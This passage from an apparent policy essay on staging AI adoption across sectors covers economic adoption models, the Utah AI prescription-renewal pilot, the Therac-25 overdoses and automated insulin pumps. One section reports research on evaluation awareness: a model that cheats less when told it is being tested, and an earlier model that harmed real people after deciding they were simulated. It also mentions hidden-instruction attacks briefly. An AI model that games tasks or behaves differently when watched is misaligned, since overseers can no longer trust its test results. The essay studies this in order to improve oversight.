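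A tax on using the new technology can correct this if the government sets it separately for each sector. The right tax equals the expected damage that the firm leaves out of its calculation, so it is higher where the sector is more likely to be unable to switch back. Setting it requires the government to know a lot about each sector. A uniform tax requires less knowledge and delays adoption in every sector, but it can't change the order of adoption, because the firms that bear the least damage still go first.

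Acemoglu and Lensman propose a sandbox instead. Sectors where the damage would be below a set level may use the technology freely, and the rest must wait until a set date. ("Sandbox" more often means a supervised trial under relaxed rules, like Utah's for prescription renewals.) Acemoglu and Lensman prove that when firms don't bear all of the damage, some choice of level and date is always better than leaving firms alone. The government needs to know only whether each sector is above or below the level.

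The proof assumes that all sectors are equally likely to get stuck, so the line between sectors that go ahead and sectors that wait depends only on damages. In the table above, a regulator using that line could hold back the sector with damages of 5 and let in the one with damages of 2, when it should do the reverse. It would do better to draw the line by the expected damage from getting stuck, which also takes into account the chance that the sector can't return.

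### Learning by using the technology

In this model, people learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this partly for simplicity, but they also argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that many harms come to light only when the technology is in use. If so, a country that waits may learn nothing, which can be a reason to start sooner rather than delay.

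Gans's model has two periods. Using the technology everywhere brings a benefit b in each period, and if it is harmful, it also does damage d. The regulator thinks it is harmful with probability p and values the second period at a fraction v of the first. The more widely people use the technology in the first period, the more likely they are to discover any harm, and with full adoption they are certain to. If b is 1, d is 5 and v is 0.9, and there were nothing to learn, adoption would be worthwhile up to a p of 20%, where the expected damage equals the benefit.

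Suppose first that the regulator can withdraw the technology. Full adoption brings b − pd in the first period. In the second, the regulator keeps the technology if it is safe, which has probability 1 − p, and otherwise withdraws it and gets nothing. The total is

**b − pd + v(1 − p)b**

This is positive as long as p is below (1 + v)b/(d + vb), which is 1.9/5.9, or about 32%. (The 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which would give 46%, but the plus sign follows from its payoff expression.) At a risk of 30%, the regulator expects to lose 0.5 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second, so the first-period loss is worth accepting for what the regulator learns.

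If adoption is permanent, the regulator has to be much more careful. Consider the last few firms to adopt. Per unit of adoption, they add b − pd in the first period. If the technology turns out to be harmful, they can't stop, so they add a further loss of d − b in the second. If it turns out to be safe, they could have joined in the second period anyway. Letting them in at once is therefore best only if

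**b − pd ≥ vp(d − b)**

So p can be at most b/(d + v(d − b)) = 1/8.6, or about 12%. Being unable to switch back lowers the acceptable risk from 32% to 12%, with the benefit and the damage unchanged.

In this example, when the risk is between 12% and about 23%, the regulator should adopt in part of the economy and decide on the rest later, even though the partial adoption can't be undone. At a risk of 20%, full adoption and no adoption are both worth zero, but starting with half the economy is worth 0.18, because that half reveals the harm half the time and the other half can then stay out.

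Gans allows adoption to mean either how intensively people use AI or how many areas they use it in. If it means the number of sectors, the regulator can choose which ones go first, and the two models fit together well. The sectors that can switch back should go first because they produce evidence with the least risk of getting stuck, and the others should wait for that evidence. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) similarly recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage, rather than a pause.

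People learn from using a technology only if they can see the harm it does. Suppose that even full adoption revealed a harmful technology only half the time, as might happen with wrong decisions about benefits that nobody appeals. The limit for reversible adoption would then fall from 32% to about 25%, because the regulator would often continue without knowing about the harm. A sector where harm is hard to see is therefore a worse place to start than its reversibility suggests.

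Gans also accepts that some learning can happen before release. Regulators already screen medicines and building products this way, and it works when the product behaves the same in the laboratory as in use. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product, as students may when AI can do their homework. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a compromise in which the regulator either releases a system at once or has its developer test it in a sandbox first. After a sandbox test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the system to the public or withdraw it.

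### Speed limits and the cost of delay

Some harms become visible only after both wide use and time. A hospital could use an AI tool on thousands of patients in a month without learning how it affects them ten years later, and ten years of laboratory work would not show how doctors' habits change. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both learning from use and learning over time in one model, in which nobody can undo an increase in the technology's use.

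One proposal is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much a firm may expand its use of the technology in each period. The regulator works out how fast it would expand use if it ran the technology itself, given what it knows at the time, and forbids the firm to go faster. The cap rises when the evidence is favorable and stays the same when it is unfavorable.

The speed limit works even if the firm knows more than the regulator, and even if it gains more from success or loses less from failure than society does. If a firm with those incentives still holds back, its reasons are probably good enough for society too, so the regulator loses nothing by letting it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result across every way the firm might learn and every such difference in interests. Of the rules with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator never has reason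 to abandon halfway through.

For sectors, this favours a schedule that responds to evidence over one with fixed dates. If prescription renewals go badly in the third year, the sectors after them should not start in the fourth just because they were scheduled to. A regulator cannot get the right pace from the model alone, because it depends on beliefs about the risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because the more powerful systems that followed had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal.

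A slow schedule can also cause irreversible harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this point about precaution in general. He argues that acting and waiting can both cause irreversible losses, so a rule against taking irreversible risks may forbid both. A patient's death is irreversible whether it happens because a hospital had to wait for a better dosing system or because that system gave an overdose. The OECD makes the related point that money invested in equipment with only one use is also hard to recover.

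The gain on the left-hand side of the adoption condition accounts for this loss. In the example above, the sector with damages of 3 and a 90% chance of getting stuck waits until year 43. It could adopt in year 16 if the new technology were already about 73% better than the old one, rather than 10% better. An improvement that large is possible in a sector where human error kills many people, and if AI offers it, the sector should not wait merely because switching back would be hard. But anyone making this argument has to show that AI would prevent the deaths, and should first check whether prior approval, which is much easier to reverse, would prevent most of them too.

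### Whether a quiet start is evidence

The case for an order of sectors assumes that experience with AI in one sector is evidence about its risks in others, and both models build this in. In Gans's model, use anywhere reveals a harm that would occur everywhere. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, people come to think all sectors are safer as years pass without a disaster, and the results stay the same even if each sector has its own disaster. A real regulator has to ask whether several good years of AI in scheduling and software are any evidence about the risks of AI on the electricity grid.

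How much a successful trial in an early sector lowers the risk in a late one depends on how many of the possible faults the sectors share. Suppose the risk in the late sector starts at 20%, and the early trial would reveal any shared fault 80% of the time. If the trial reveals no fault, the risk in the late sector falls to about 5% if every fault is shared and about 13% if half are, but stays at 20% if none are. With the numbers from Gans's example, 5% is low enough for full, permanent adoption and 13% is slightly too high. Whether the trial justifies opening the late sector therefore depends on the fraction of faults that are shared, which nobody has measured.

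General-purpose models probably share more faults across sectors than older machines did. A power-line relay and a share-trading program have almost nothing in common, but the same AI model may answer a bank's customers and write a hospital's letters. If outsiders can trick it with hidden instructions at the bank, the hospital should expect the same problem. Finding a fault in an early sector is therefore very informative for later ones, more so than finding none, because an early sector can reveal only the faults that its own uses trigger.

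Success in an easy sector may also depend on being able to make mistakes there. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about the system's average performance over a long time. Developers can then keep training the system on the cases it encounters, so when conditions change, it may do badly for a while but adapts before anything irreversible happens.

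Christiano makes this precise by multiplying the most harm one bad decision can do by the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can correct it. The product is the most damage the system can do in that time, and it has to be small compared with everything at stake. It is nearly the same quantity as the damage before the stop, with retraining in place of the off switch. If the product is small, the aim is for the system's total shortfall against a well-behaved one to grow only with the square root of the number of decisions. A hundred times as many decisions would then produce only ten times the shortfall, so the average shortfall per decision would keep falling. Mathematicians can prove such a bound for simple learning problems but not for neural networks, where Christiano expects something similar to hold.

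Meeting scheduling and most software work fit this description, but missile defence does not. A good record in scheduling therefore shows that the system can learn from its errors without causing unacceptable harm. In missile defence, a single error may be unacceptable, so the system has to get rare cases right before it has seen them. Christiano treats handling catastrophes as a separate problem from low-stakes alignment, and solving one does not solve the other. Even a low-stakes sector can go badly wrong if people can't understand what the AI is doing, because it may get worse through thousands of changes that are each too small to notice.

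Simple statistics support the same conclusion. If a system takes a million similar actions without a disaster, one can be about 95% confident that the true rate of disasters is below three in a million. That is reassuring for sending emails, but much less so for an action that could black out a region. The estimate also no longer applies if the late sector uses a newer model or gives it different work.

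A further difficulty is that an AI model, unlike a relay or other older machine, may behave differently when it is being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

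Some early evidence suggests that a model behaves differently when it considers that it might be in a test, though it need not. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave the related model Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version (57% against 53%). The author calls this work, which took a few days and covered one task, very tentative.

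Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model's awareness of a test had affected a specific choice, up from 36% for its Opus 5.5 model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The direction is not obvious, since *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier model acted harmfully towards real people after wrongly concluding that they were simulated.

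These findings support Gans's side of the argument about learning, because real use should be harder to mistake for a test than a laboratory exercise. They also limit what a pilot can show. A model may classify a closely monitored trial in a harmless sector as a test. If it behaves well for that reason, it may behave differently during routine work at a power company. Nobody has yet compared the same model's behaviour across sectors in this way, so a regulator can't assume that its behaviour will stay the same.

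A long period without a disaster can also mislead firms. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes "weak optimism", in which a firm becomes just confident enough to continue at a point where society, with the same information, would stop. This is most likely when harms are rare and extreme, since each month without a disaster looks like evidence of safety. The paper recommends a limit that stays fixed however confident the firm becomes, and changes only when the regulator's own beliefs change.

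Later discoveries can also change how we should interpret a period with few reported problems, as Koh and Sanguanmoo point out in their newer model. Suppose an agent handles benefit claims for two years with hardly any complaints, and auditors then find that the people it wrongly refused never learned that they could complain. The low number of complaints was no evidence of safety, and any sector that handed control to AI because of it did so too soon. A sector that can't switch back would learn this too late to correct the mistake.

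A regulator should therefore give less weight to an early sector's incident-free record the more the late sector differs in its faults, its stakes and the work the model does there. Much of the evidence has to come from the late sector itself, under an arrangement that people can still reverse. Under prior approval, for example, the system can propose actions for the real grid for a year while engineers record which ones would have caused damage. This tests the model on the work it would do in that sector, and the delay it causes is easy to measure.

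## Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an AI on prescription renewals in roughly this way. In January 2026 the state launched a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI answers health questions and connects patients with doctors by video. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the system as the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills.

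The state has authorised more than the AI has done so far. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026, seven months after launch. In that phase a doctor has to approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, and control begins to pass to the AI only in phase two.

### The waiver and the steps of a renewal

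Utah created a regulatory sandbox for AI in 2024, which allows supervised trials under relaxed rules. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can temporarily adjust how a rule applies to one product, but only if the agency that regulates the industry also signs.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic's AI prescription renewals. The parties signed it in October 2025, although its title still calls it a draft. Utah's licensing division promises not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice and not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies. Either the office or the company may end the agreement at any time, for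 any reason.

To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The AI reads the drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, a national prescription database. If the database holds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the patient to a doctor. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can also refer it to a doctor.

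The agreement loosens the doctors' control in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors do | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | Prior approval |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Review every renewal afterwards | Handover, with full review |
| 3 | All later patients | Review 5–10% of renewals each month | Handover, with sampling |

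Some accounts, including Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, put the first threshold much higher than the agreement does. In Hooper Lundy's account, doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would mean 2,250 reviews across the nine classes on the agreement's list. The agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients in total. Because the list has 192 drugs, that is little more than one patient per drug, and some drugs may reach phase two before a doctor has checked a single renewal for them.

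Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but the plan requires a review of every case unless the office has amended it in writing.

The agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase but sets no pass marks. The state has since added that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two. The thresholds are also based on the number of patients rather than time, so a busy service could get through 250 patients in a week, long before any had finished a 90-day supply. Utah has moved much more slowly in practice, but the agreement doesn't require it to.

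### What the agreement rates measure

Before the launch, Doctronic's best-known figure was a 99.2% match between its AI's treatment plans and those of doctors in 500 cases. State officials said the study helped inform their decision, according to Medical Economics (2026). But the cases were urgent-care visits, not renewals, and the company's founders co-wrote the study.

Matching the clinician's treatment was also an easy test. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the 500 cases, so in at least 91 cases they recommended matching treatment for different leading diagnoses. This can be reasonable, since many minor illnesses need the same treatment. In a renewal, however, someone has already chosen the drug, and the difficult part is noticing what has changed since.

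In May 2026, the state published its first results on actual renewals, covering five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). A second doctor reviewed these cases and usually thought the renewal was fine. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) presents the main figures as early data in October, but they are the May figures.

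Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewing 720. The first doctor would question about 65 of these, and about 22 would still be in doubt after a second doctor reviewed them. The AI would refer the other 280 to a doctor, who would consider about 87 of those referrals overcautious. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes the state's comment that overcaution in a new system is "appropriate and welcome".

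The 97% is less informative than the 91%. A second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had doubts about, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes the stronger claim that doctors agree with the AI as often as with each other. To test that properly, two doctors would have to review the same random sample independently.

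Even a perfect agreement rate would not show that the renewals were safe. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed each case using the information the AI had gathered. If that information omits a painkiller the patient has just started taking, the doctor may not find out about it either, and both could approve a dangerous renewal. The American College of Physicians (2026) adds that doctors may trust a machine's recommendation too much, which would also raise the agreement rate.

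About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thinks are unlikely to hurt typical users. The state has since begun an independent review. The numbers are still small, so even if none of the first 250 patients came to serious harm, one could be 95% confident only that the rate of serious harm was below about 1.2%.

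### The dispute with the medical board

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for its immediate suspension. They argued that every refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and interactions and assess whether the drug still works. Without such a check, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

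Officials refused the next day, pointing out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for phase one, but it does not address phase three. In July, the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The American College of Physicians had urged the board in June to oppose any such step without independently validated evidence. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

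Critics also objected that the AI could not see patients' health records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not their blood tests, new diagnoses or a specialist's decision to stop a drug. On 6 May the state responded with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which compares three options:

- **Require it:** the AI may renew only if it can retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepts a free video visit with a clinician.
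- **Encourage it:** the AI recommends one or the other, and records the reason if the patient declines.
- **Change nothing.**

The office recommended the second option, partly because a strict rule would shut out patients without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. But those patients could take the free visit, so the strict rule would exclude only those who refused it. The office also argued that the drug list already leaves out the drugs for which records matter most. That is hard to reconcile with the same memorandum's call for laboratory results on file for two drugs on the list, the blood thinner apixaban and the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone.

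The office's comparison with existing practice is more persuasive. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, usually for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. Clinics often process refill requests in a queue, with little review of each patient. But the office concedes that a pharmacist at least talks to the patient face to face, and that records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

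The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, while states regulate the practice of medicine. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, disagrees and finds that the tool meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance. Public Citizen, a consumer group, cites a *New England Journal of Medicine* article that makes a similar argument. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Utah will therefore decide whether to start phase two.

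### How renewals do on the four criteria

A wrong renewal usually takes a long time to cause harm. The patient has already been taking the drug at the same dose, so the renewal mostly prolongs a slow problem, such as a blood pressure drug gradually disturbing the body's salts. But someone on a blood thinner who has just started taking ibuprofen may bleed within days.

The AI is easy to stop, but patients may already have the pills. For them, override time lasts until someone reaches them and they stop taking the drug. Suppose a wrong renewal would first cause lasting harm after 14 days, and reaching the patient takes three days. If a doctor reviews the renewal after two days, as might happen in phase two, the time margin is nine days. If the review comes at the end of the month, as might happen in phase three, the margin is −19 days.

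In phase three, doctors review only a 5–10% sample of renewals, so any single mistake has at least a 90% chance of escaping review. If a fault produces 20 bad renewals a month, a 5% sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has an 88% chance. Sampling is therefore a fairly good way to find a repeated fault, provided the reviewer recognises it, but it does little to protect an individual patient.

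The main weakness is that harm is hard to observe. Bleeding, falls and kidney failure are common among older patients on several drugs, so a hospital that treats one of these problems may never connect it to a renewal two months earlier. The company has to report bad outcomes it becomes aware of, but it may not hear about this one, so a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. A better test would compare hospital admissions between patients whose prescriptions the AI renewed and similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs.

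Automatic renewal could also remove a chance to notice problems. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to call the patient in for a check-up. The agreement preserves some of these check-ups by limiting how many renewals a patient can get without seeing a clinician.

How reversible the harm is depends on the drug. Patients who are harmed also need someone to compensate them, but Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the office proposed striking the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The company has malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

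Delay can also cause harm. The memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Only some of these patients miss doses because a renewal was hard to get, and the pilot has not yet shown that the AI helps.

### What the exclusion list follows

The AI may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan. HLTH (2026) lists narcotics, stimulants (the usual drugs for ADHD), injectables and short-term antibiotics among the exclusions. The office adds drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. If reversibility of harm had determined the list, some drugs would be on the wrong side of it:

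| Drug | Possible harm from a wrong renewal | Can people undo it? | Status in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cetirizine, for allergies | Drowsiness | Yes, by stopping | Allowed |
| Apixaban, a blood thinner | Bleeding in the brain | Often not | Allowed; the state asked for extra checks in May 2026 |
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | A fatal heart rhythm | No | Allowed at first; the state asked for its removal in May 2026 |
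| Stimulants, for ADHD | Misuse, resale or dependence | Partly | Excluded |
| Insulin, an injectable | Dangerously low blood sugar within hours | Usually, if someone treats it in time | Excluded |

There are several reasons for the exclusions. Controlled substances are excluded because they can be abused and because a state cannot waive federal drug law. The rule on abuse has gaps, since the list of permitted drugs includes a headache pill containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming. The exclusion of drugs that need laboratory monitoring is about observability, because the damage shows up in a blood test before the patient feels it. The ban on new drugs and changed treatment comes closest to the four criteria, since it limits the AI to drugs the patient has already tolerated.

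The potential for abuse is still a good reason to exclude a drug. The AI depends on what patients tell it, and someone who wants opioids has a reason to lie, like the attackers in Ghanem's criteria. But this reason is separate from reversibility, and an exclusion list based mainly on abuse can allow a drug that kills when a renewal is wrong.

The safeguards the office proposed in May match the reversibility of harm much more closely. Before renewing apixaban or two similar drugs, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first renewal would cover only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor after about 90 days. Shorter renewals limit the harm from an unnoticed error because the patient runs out of pills sooner.

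### The sandbox as a staged handover

Utah's sandbox admits one product at a time, which suits an order based on tasks, whereas the sandbox in Acemoglu and Lensman's model admits whole sectors. The handover is easy to reverse at this scale because the permission lasts 12 months from October 2025, with one possible extension of up to 12 months, and doctors elsewhere still renew prescriptions in the usual way.

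Prior approval is a limited test because doctors stop the renewals they consider wrong before anyone can see what harm they would have done. Phase two will be the first trial of the AI's own decisions, and it should be fairly safe for slow-acting drugs if doctors review each case within a day or two. The agreement moves all the drugs to the next phase together, but it would make more sense to let allergy pills reach phase three while blood thinners stay under prior approval.

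The sandbox is already growing. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the state has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals. One pilot covers first-time acne prescriptions, for patients who may never have taken the drug, even though Doctronic's renewals were still in phase one in August. The office takes applications from companies in any industry, so the order in which tasks enter the sandbox depends largely on who applies.

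## Two machines that dose patients

Utah does not let its AI renew insulin prescriptions, but pumps already choose insulin doses by themselves, day and night, for people with type 1 diabetes. The pumps do well on most of the four criteria because insulin acts slowly and sugar counteracts it. The Therac-25, a radiation machine from the 1980s, did badly on all four. A list that treated medicine as one sector would rank both machines the same.

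### How the Therac-25 gave overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours, and eleven hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada installed one. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

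The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment at a target, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the radiation produced. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. The strong beam was safe only with the turntable in the X-ray position.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The computer had already begun to set the magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. It checked for changes only while setting the first magnet, so it did not detect hers. Another part of the program, running at the same time, registered the change and moved the turntable to the electron position.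 The patient then received a beam of X-ray strength with nothing in place to weaken or spread it.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Only a fast typist could trigger it. The hospital's physicist had to practise before he could reproduce the fault, and AECL's engineers failed until he told them to type faster.

The operator had, in a sense, given prior approval. The screen showed the prescription she wanted, marked as verified, and she pressed the key that turned on the beam. But the machine's settings did not match what she had approved on the screen. Prior approval would fail in the same way if an AI agent displayed one plan and carried out another.

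An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault but injured nobody. Its separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks kept the beam off if the settings were wrong. Each new class of students learning on a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago made odd typing mistakes and blew fuses, sometimes three times a week. AECL left many of these protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The Therac-20's good record reflected both its software and its interlocks, so it was poor evidence about the software alone. An AI system's good record under prior approval, as in the first phase of Utah's pilot, is similarly poor evidence about the AI alone.

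AECL's 1983 safety analysis didn't consider programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without giving a reason. The machine in Tyler treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident.

### Malfunction 54

The Therac-25 in Tyler stopped itself, but too late. Its software cut the power only after three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, on a spot about a centimetre across, when the doctor had prescribed 180 rads. Even if the operator had seen the true dose instantly and needed only one second to hit a stop button, her time margin would have been −0.7 seconds at best. The injury was irreversible, and the patient died five months later.

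After the first dose, the machine paused and would have waited as long as the operator liked. She had time to prevent the second dose but lacked the information she needed. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. The manual did not explain the code. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low.

An operator only had to press "P", for "proceed", to continue. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, and a therapist at another clinic counted about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator pressed the key, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to find help. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The year before, an operator in Hamilton, Ontario, had pressed "P" four times while the display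 kept showing "no dose". That patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

The displays were wrong because the beam overwhelmed the ion chambers that measured it, causing them to give a low reading. The computer and the operator both depended on these chambers. The only independent evidence in the room was what the patient felt, and staff didn't believe the patients. In Marietta, Georgia, a woman said at once that the machine had burned her, and the technician told her this was impossible. About two weeks later, the physicist noticed a matching red mark on her back, as if a burn had gone right through her. Her doctors had meanwhile kept sending her for more treatment on the same machine.

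In Yakima, Washington, hospital staff suspected that a heating pad had burned a patient, and they X-rayed it to compare its wires with her burns. AECL wrote that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused the injury. The hospital recognised that she had been overdosed only about a year later, after the machine had injured someone else there.

The delay in detecting overdoses therefore made no difference to a patient's first dose, but it mattered a great deal to the next patient. Five people had been overdosed by the time the Tyler physicist took his machine out of service, ten months after the first known overdose.

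The sixth accident came from a different bug. While the machine waited to start, a counter went up by one each time the program repeated its checks. On every 256th repetition the counter rolled over to zero, and the program skipped the turntable check. In January 1987 the Yakima operator pressed a button when the counter was at zero. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

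Fixing each bug as it turned up was not enough. In February 1987, the FDA asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop routine treatment. AECL then added a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did, and a separate sensor for the turntable's position, which a consultant had recommended in September 1985.

This remedy applies to AI better than the details of the bugs do. A trained model may have no faulty line of code to find, but a circuit that measures the beam independently can detect a wrong dose whatever the cause. The circuit has to stay independent, though, and Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, her thirty-year retrospective, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

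### How automated insulin delivery works

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can lower their glucose enough within hours to cause a seizure or death. Too little lets glucose rise, which damages the eyes and kidneys over years, and a severe lack can lead within hours or days to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids.

In an automated insulin system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program predicts where it is heading, and a pump adjusts the insulin. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* reports that one widely studied app, CamAPS FX, makes an adjustment every 8 to 12 minutes. If glucose is low or falling towards a low level, the system can suspend insulin and sound an alarm so that the wearer eats some sugar. This is supervised autonomy, because the patient oversees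 the system but nobody approves the individual doses.

Developers handed over these powers in stages. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) describes an early plan that started with pumps that could only suspend insulin, added prediction, and then moved to hybrid systems. A hybrid system makes the small background adjustments itself, but the wearer enters the carbohydrates in each meal. A wrong suspension usually does harm more slowly than a wrong large dose, so the plan roughly followed the order the four criteria would give. Its last stage hands over the meal doses too.

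The best-known early result came from a hybrid system called Control-IQ. In a 2019 randomised trial of 168 patients, those using the system increased their time in the target glucose range of 70 to 180 mg/dL from 61% to 71%, or by about 2.4 hours a day. UVA Health's *Artificial pancreas system better controls blood glucose levels than current technology* reported that the system worked better than existing treatment.

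### Trials without meal entries

Newer systems control glucose only slightly less well without meal entries. In *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) put 73 adults on the same open-source system for 12 weeks, then had about half of them stop entering meals for another 12. At the end, glucose was in range 66% of the time for those who had stopped and 69% for those who had continued. Adjusted for each group's starting level, the difference was 2.2 percentage points, but the data were also compatible with a loss of up to 6.2 points, or about an hour and a half a day.

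Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discusses a first trial of another system, MiniMed Vivera, in which 24 adults spent three weeks under each of three arrangements. Their glucose was in range 82.3% of the time when they entered every meal, 73.8% when they entered none, and 76.7% when they chose for themselves. Under all three, they spent between 0.2% and 0.3% of the time, or three to four minutes a day, below 54 mg/dL, a seriously low level. The drop in time in range was therefore probably mostly due to high glucose, which does harm more slowly but can cause irreversible damage over years.

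The 24 Vivera participants already controlled their diabetes well. None had a serious adverse event caused by the device, but with so few people, we can be 95% confident only that the risk over the nine weeks is below about 12%.

Patients and regulators have gone ahead without waiting for larger studies. Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature* reports the launch, after European approval in January 2026, of a mode that needs no carbohydrate counts or manual meal doses. Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D* describes a US trial of up to 350 adults with type 2 diabetes.

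Current AI is also entering the loop. UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to artificial pancreas enhances efficiency, study finds* describes a neural network that can learn from the wearer's data, and Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, mentions neural-network systems in late-stage trials. It is still uncertain how quickly they adapt when someone's activity changes from day to day. Isaacs also covers a new consensus standard that applies the same tests to every fully automated system, whatever technology it uses. For example, wearers must spend less than 1% of their time below 54 mg/dL. Such tests are a sensible way to judge a controller whose workings are hard to inspect, although an average like this can hide a rare disaster.

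### Time to correct a wrong dose

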